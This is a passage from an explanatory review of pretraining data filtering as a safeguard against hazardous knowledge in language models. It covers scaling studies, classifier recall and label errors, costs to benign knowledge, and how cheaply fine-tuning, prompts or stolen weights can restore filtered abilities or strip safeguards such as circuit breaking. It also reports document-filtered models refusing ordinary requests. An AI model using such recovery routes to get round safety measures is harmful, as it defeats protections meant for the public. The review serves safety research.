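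Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The training data consisted mostly of general web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for specialised code) together added about 1%. One series of filtered models trained on the general text and virology but not the other three subjects. Larger models in this series fell further behind unfiltered models on the missing subjects but stayed close on general text and virology. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters.

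Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model gets better at predicting a nuclear physics paper mainly by learning grammar, common words and the usual structure of a paper. It can learn all of these from other text, so filtering has little effect on it. In their explanation, a large unfiltered model also learns the physics, which a filtered one can't learn from text on other subjects.

This fits the deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, in which removing the documents behind rare facts made little difference because the model had learned few of those facts anyway.

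*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. It compares models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral proteins in the data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

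Filtering made predictions of hidden amino acids in viral proteins worse at every size, and more so in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict how a mutation affects a protein, scoring them by how well their ranking of mutations matched laboratory results (1 is a perfect match). This table shows how much the score improved between the smallest and largest models:

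| Proteins tested | Unfiltered models | Models trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

With increasing size, the filtered models gained 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, with a wide 95% interval of 13% to 60%, and 99% as much on other proteins. All the models trained for the same number of tokens, so these gains must come from size, not extra exposures. But one virus family accounted for most of the damage from filtering, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

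Broader filters had a stronger effect, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but did only 1.6 times as much damage. The narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed, which suggests that the models couldn't learn much about one family from the others. Hazardous knowledge in text may be harder to isolate, since a capable model can sometimes work out a missing detail from general science.

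Filtered models can still learn more about the forget domain as they grow, even when the gap widens. The filtered protein models improved on viral proteins, only more slowly. With a slowdown of 30, a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with roughly 330 million. A much larger filtered model could therefore know more about the forget domain than a small unfiltered one.

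Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. None of these experiments rules this out, since the largest filtered model had 6.9 billion parameters and the scaling studies stopped at 5 billion.

### Missed documents and wrong labels

O'Brien and colleagues measured the keyword list's 98% recall on biology papers they had held back when building it, and on rewritten versions of those papers. Recall rose to 98.2% when they added about 1,000 relevant web documents, but they had taken these from documents the list had already flagged, so none could count as a miss. The true recall on web pages is unknown and may well be lower, since a popular article uses fewer technical terms than a paper.

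Low recall can make filtering nearly useless. Roland and colleagues tested this by hiding the subject labels of half the training data, so about half the sensitive text stayed in. The filtered model reached the same loss that the unfiltered model had 85% of the way through its own training run, so filtering had set it back very little.

Roland and colleagues also tested an alternative called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Labelled text on the subject always updates its module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network, and the developer can later remove the module. With half the labels missing, this method reduced the figure to 60%. They suggest that once labelled text has made a module specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly strengthens that module too, but they have not yet confirmed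 this.

Wrong labels cause similar problems. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a share of their token labels and trained models on the results. Small increases in the error rate weakened the filter considerably when the labels were good, and less when they were already poor. Even their best classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels about 11% of the time, though some of those labels were wrong.

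One remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it removes anything doubtful. This catches more of the forget domain, but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that larger models could make up for much of this loss by learning the harmless material from what remained, but the most aggressive filters still made the models worse at everything.

Developers may not need perfect labels to train a good classifier. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, and their filters were only slightly worse. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels became more accurate than that classifier, but document classifiers did not.

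Even with better labels, these classifiers would detect text about a subject, which is not always the text that improves a model's abilities in it. A document on general laboratory methods, for example, might help a model with a dangerous task without mentioning anything dangerous.

### The cost to benign knowledge

Filters that catch nearly all hazardous text also remove a lot of harmless text. The two-stage filter with a 50% threshold removed only about one in nine of the documents the keyword list flagged. If the classifier was roughly right, most of what the list removed when used alone was ordinary biology and medicine.

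The models trained with the keyword filter did almost as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. They had replaced some of the removed text with approved scientific documents, which may have helped the filtered models' scores.

However, broad tests can hide large losses in a few subjects. If a filter lowered a model's score by 20 points in two of the 57 MMLU subjects, the average would fall by only about 0.7 points, less than the 1.7-point drop that O'Brien and colleagues measured with the keyword filter. Anthropic tested chemistry and biology separately and found no significant drop, which is more reassuring. But those questions were at school and college level, and filtering is most likely to harm the specialist knowledge that researchers in the filtered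 field need.

A model that knows nothing about a subject may also fail to recognise which requests to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions but answer others. Models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Token filtering also made it harder to tell one medical field from another, so a developer could probably train such a model to refuse a whole subject but not to refuse only parts of it.

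Developers have published few details of their filters. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how they measured the effect. In 2026, a member of Anthropic's safeguards staff publicly described less encouraging results than those of the company's earlier experiment. Removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects, and broader filtering gave mixed results. The employee expected that making models truly unhelpful with such weapons would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Anthropic chose to rely on classifiers that screen conversations instead.

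This account does not necessarily conflict with the results from O'Brien and colleagues. The account gives no scores, model sizes or filter designs, and it sets a higher standard. A model can score near chance on a WMDP test and still help someone with access to the right documents. Filtering may also work less well in frontier models, which can infer more from general science, but no published experiment has tested this at that scale.

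Developers could avoid part of the trade-off by giving the public a filtered model and vetted researchers a more knowledgeable one. Ordinary filtering requires a separate training run for each version, so the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared took five times the compute of a single model. GRAM produced all five in one run, with similar results in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

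## How filtered knowledge returns after pretraining

Filtering controls what a model learns only while its developer is training it. Once the weights are public, other people can train the model on the missing text. Anyone who can use the model can also put the text in a prompt. Either way, the model already has the general skills it needs, such as reading scientific prose and linking a name to its attributes, and lacks only exposure to particular facts.

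Further training can supply those exposures much faster than pretraining does. Suppose 25 documents state an expert fact. In a pretraining run of 500 billion tokens, they give one exposure every 20 billion tokens, roughly the limit estimated earlier for a seven-billion-parameter model. In a specialist collection of 150 million tokens, the same documents give one exposure every 6 million tokens, so the model has little time to forget the fact between exposures.

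### Resistance to further training

The usual alternative to filtering is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or suppress what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo these safeguards. They compared their filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen subject. They trained the models on text about the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the safeguards added to finished models.

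Circuit breaking also failed quickly after further training on general text unrelated to biology, whereas the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. This suggests that circuit breaking mostly hides knowledge that the weights still contain. The medical-code experiment showed that models relearn such knowledge quickly. Companies often adapt open models to their own documents, so even well-meaning users could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

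Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They trained filtered and unlearned models on medical text until each predicted it as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as an unlearning method applied after pretraining. Loss masking took 3 times as many tokens as unlearning, and token removal took 13 times as many. The unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical text than any filtered model, but it improved sharply within a few steps.

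The two studies' results probably differ partly because they counted different things as recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer expert questions. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same test as Rathi and Radford, and its filtered one-billion-parameter model matched the unfiltered one after only about 100,000 tokens. The model can hardly have learned much medicine from so little text, so the result from O'Brien and colleagues is probably the better guide to how fast facts return.

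Even that result covers only the kinds of further training they tried, and they expect other attacks to work better. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the resistance comes from missing information at all.

### The cost of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues tested how easily the filter on their protein models could be undone by training the filtered models on the kind of data it had removed. Average performance on viral proteins returned to the unfiltered level at every model size, though some individual tests stayed below it. Predictions for other proteins got slightly worse, but this decline was far smaller than the improvement on viral proteins. The retrained 3B model then responded to another round of training almost exactly as the unfiltered model did, so the filter seems to have caused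 no lasting impairment.

The researchers recorded the computing needed for full recovery as a range, because they tested the models only at intervals. These are the costs for the hardest group of viral proteins, at their price of $4 per hour for one high-end processor:

| Model size | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 |

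Even training on data that the filter had allowed restored part of the filtered model's lost ability to predict the effects of mutations. The unfiltered model also improved, so a gap between the two remained. By contrast, the language models tested by O'Brien and colleagues recovered nothing from unrelated text. The permitted protein data was much closer to the filtered subject, which may explain the difference.

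For language models, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the 10,000 training steps in the earlier study would cost about $50, and in any case less than $100. They treat this much training as enough to reverse the filter, but full recovery would cost somewhat more if the filtered models were still behind at that point. The estimate also assumes that the person already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, though the researchers acknowledge that neither is always true. Their protein figures exclude the cost of finding data too, which is more reasonable there because most of the relevant sequences are public.

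The computing would still be fairly cheap for a much larger model. The $50 figure is for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The same training would cost about $7,000 for a model with a trillion parameters, if it used all of them on every token and needed the same number of tokens. That would also require many processors working together, which takes more skill than training a small model.

### How the cost changes with model size

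The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that recovery took a smaller share of pretraining as models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger one. The share is a ratio:

share of pretraining = tokens needed for recovery ÷ tokens used in pretraining

Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, in the usual proportion to their size, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. If recovering the filtered knowledge took the same number of tokens at every model size, that number as a share of pretraining tokens would fall as model size increased in the first study and stay level in the second.

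Glarou and Jaggi's results show how large this effect can be. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, then counted the millions of medical tokens needed to match an unfiltered model:

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
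| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The number of tokens needed to undo document filtering hardly changed as models grew, but pretraining increased from about 2.3 billion tokens to 21 billion. As a share of pretraining tokens, the number needed therefore fell to about a twelfth of its starting value. Token filtering became somewhat harder to undo, although the researchers also filtered more heavily at the largest model size.

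The different pretraining budgets do not explain everything, because the number of recovery tokens did rise in the protein study, at least at first. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the compute needed for recovery rose at least ninefold. Compute per token rose only about fourfold, so the number of tokens must have at least doubled. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, the compute needed for recovery rose threefold to sixfold and compute per token rose about fourfold, so the number of tokens may not have changed.

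Maiwald and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger gap that filtering leaves in larger models. These models learn more from each step of further training, but they have more to catch up on. The gap also widened throughout pretraining, which suggests that filters become harder to undo when models train for longer. That would be a reason to prefer the protein result as a guide to current language models, since the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 850 tokens per parameter rather than 20. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because proteins are not text.

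For someone trying to undo a filter, the total compute required matters more than the share, and it rises with size in both kinds of model. Even with document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the largest model needed about seven times as much compute as the smallest, because each token takes more compute to process in a larger model.

The last column of their table shows the results of trying to make recovery harder. During pretraining on filtered text, they regularly added a training step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. At one billion parameters, recovery then took about 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. The added steps also made the model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did. The two million tokens needed for recovery are still very little text, so the method would have to work much better on larger models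 to stop a determined person.

O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false information about the filtered subject instead. This slowed later learning slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

### Facts supplied in a prompt

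A model does not need to have stored a fact that its prompt supplies. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then tested models on the questions alone (closed-book) and with the abstract included (open-book).

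The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject, but they could still answer questions using text they were given. Models with circuit breaking did worse even with the answer in the prompt, so combining the two methods gave some protection against both further training and information supplied in the prompt. But no model resisted further training followed by an open-book test.

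The open-book test separates recalling a fact from using it, which a closed-book score combines. A filter aimed at one subject leaves general reading and reasoning largely intact, because models learn these from all kinds of text. But the test requires little reasoning, since each answer is in a short passage that a non-expert could follow. A practical task might require the model to choose which papers to read, notice that two of them conflict, or recognise that a step is missing, and background knowledge helps with all of these. The open-book result therefore shows that filtered models can use a supplied fact, but not that they can replace an expert's knowledge by searching.

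O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when a search tool can find the information, because the person could search without it. This argument was more convincing when models mainly answered questions. Current models can work through long tasks on their own, so they could read hundreds of papers and combine the results, which a search engine doesn't do. The argument still holds for information that isn't available to search, because a filtered model can't retrieve a document that nobody has published.

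### Open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The computing needed to undo a filter seems to cost less than many software subscriptions for small models and perhaps thousands of dollars for very large ones. One capable group could also retrain a model and share it, sparing others the expense. On this view, filtering only delays dangerous knowledge until someone decides to add it.

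The better argument for filtering is the difficulty of assembling the text needed to retrain a model, rather than the computing required. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that assembling good training material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and more if the material is hazardous. Someone who can find and judge such documents already knows a good deal about the subject. But nobody has measured how complete or accurate the text has to be, and capable models could help to collect it. Filtering is therefore likely to offer less protection for subjects with plenty of public literature than for those where the key documents are scarce.

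Filtering also removes casual access to dangerous knowledge. A person who downloads a filtered model gets poor answers to dangerous questions, however cleverly they word them. This should stop many people who would not bother to retrain a model, though no study described here has measured how many.

Filtering works less well for skills that overlap with useful ones. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version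 without these measures. It also beat its predecessor. The model therefore had most of the ability even before anyone outside the company could retrain it, probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill.

### Closed models

When a developer keeps the weights private, users can't retrain the model without the developer's help. They can supply the missing knowledge only through the prompt or search tools, which the developer can monitor. Filtering also makes monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford point out that an advanced model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives classifiers more text to examine. If the classifiers still miss a request, filtering helps because the model that receives it knows less.

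A filtered model's ability to use facts it is given can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers keep sensitive scientific material in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Rathi and Radford expect that a more knowledgeable version for those users would take fairly little extra training, because the developer could add the missing text late in training instead of starting again. Roland and colleagues found that knowledge is harder to recover after removing a module from GRAM, their modular alternative, than after unlearning.

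But closed models need filtering less, because developers can already block requests and ban users. The extra protection has to be worth the loss of useful knowledge, and Anthropic's preference for classifiers over broad filtering suggests that it may not always be. Filtering would matter more if someone stole the weights, because the thief could remove the classifiers at once, while the filter would still provide the same limited delay as in an open model.
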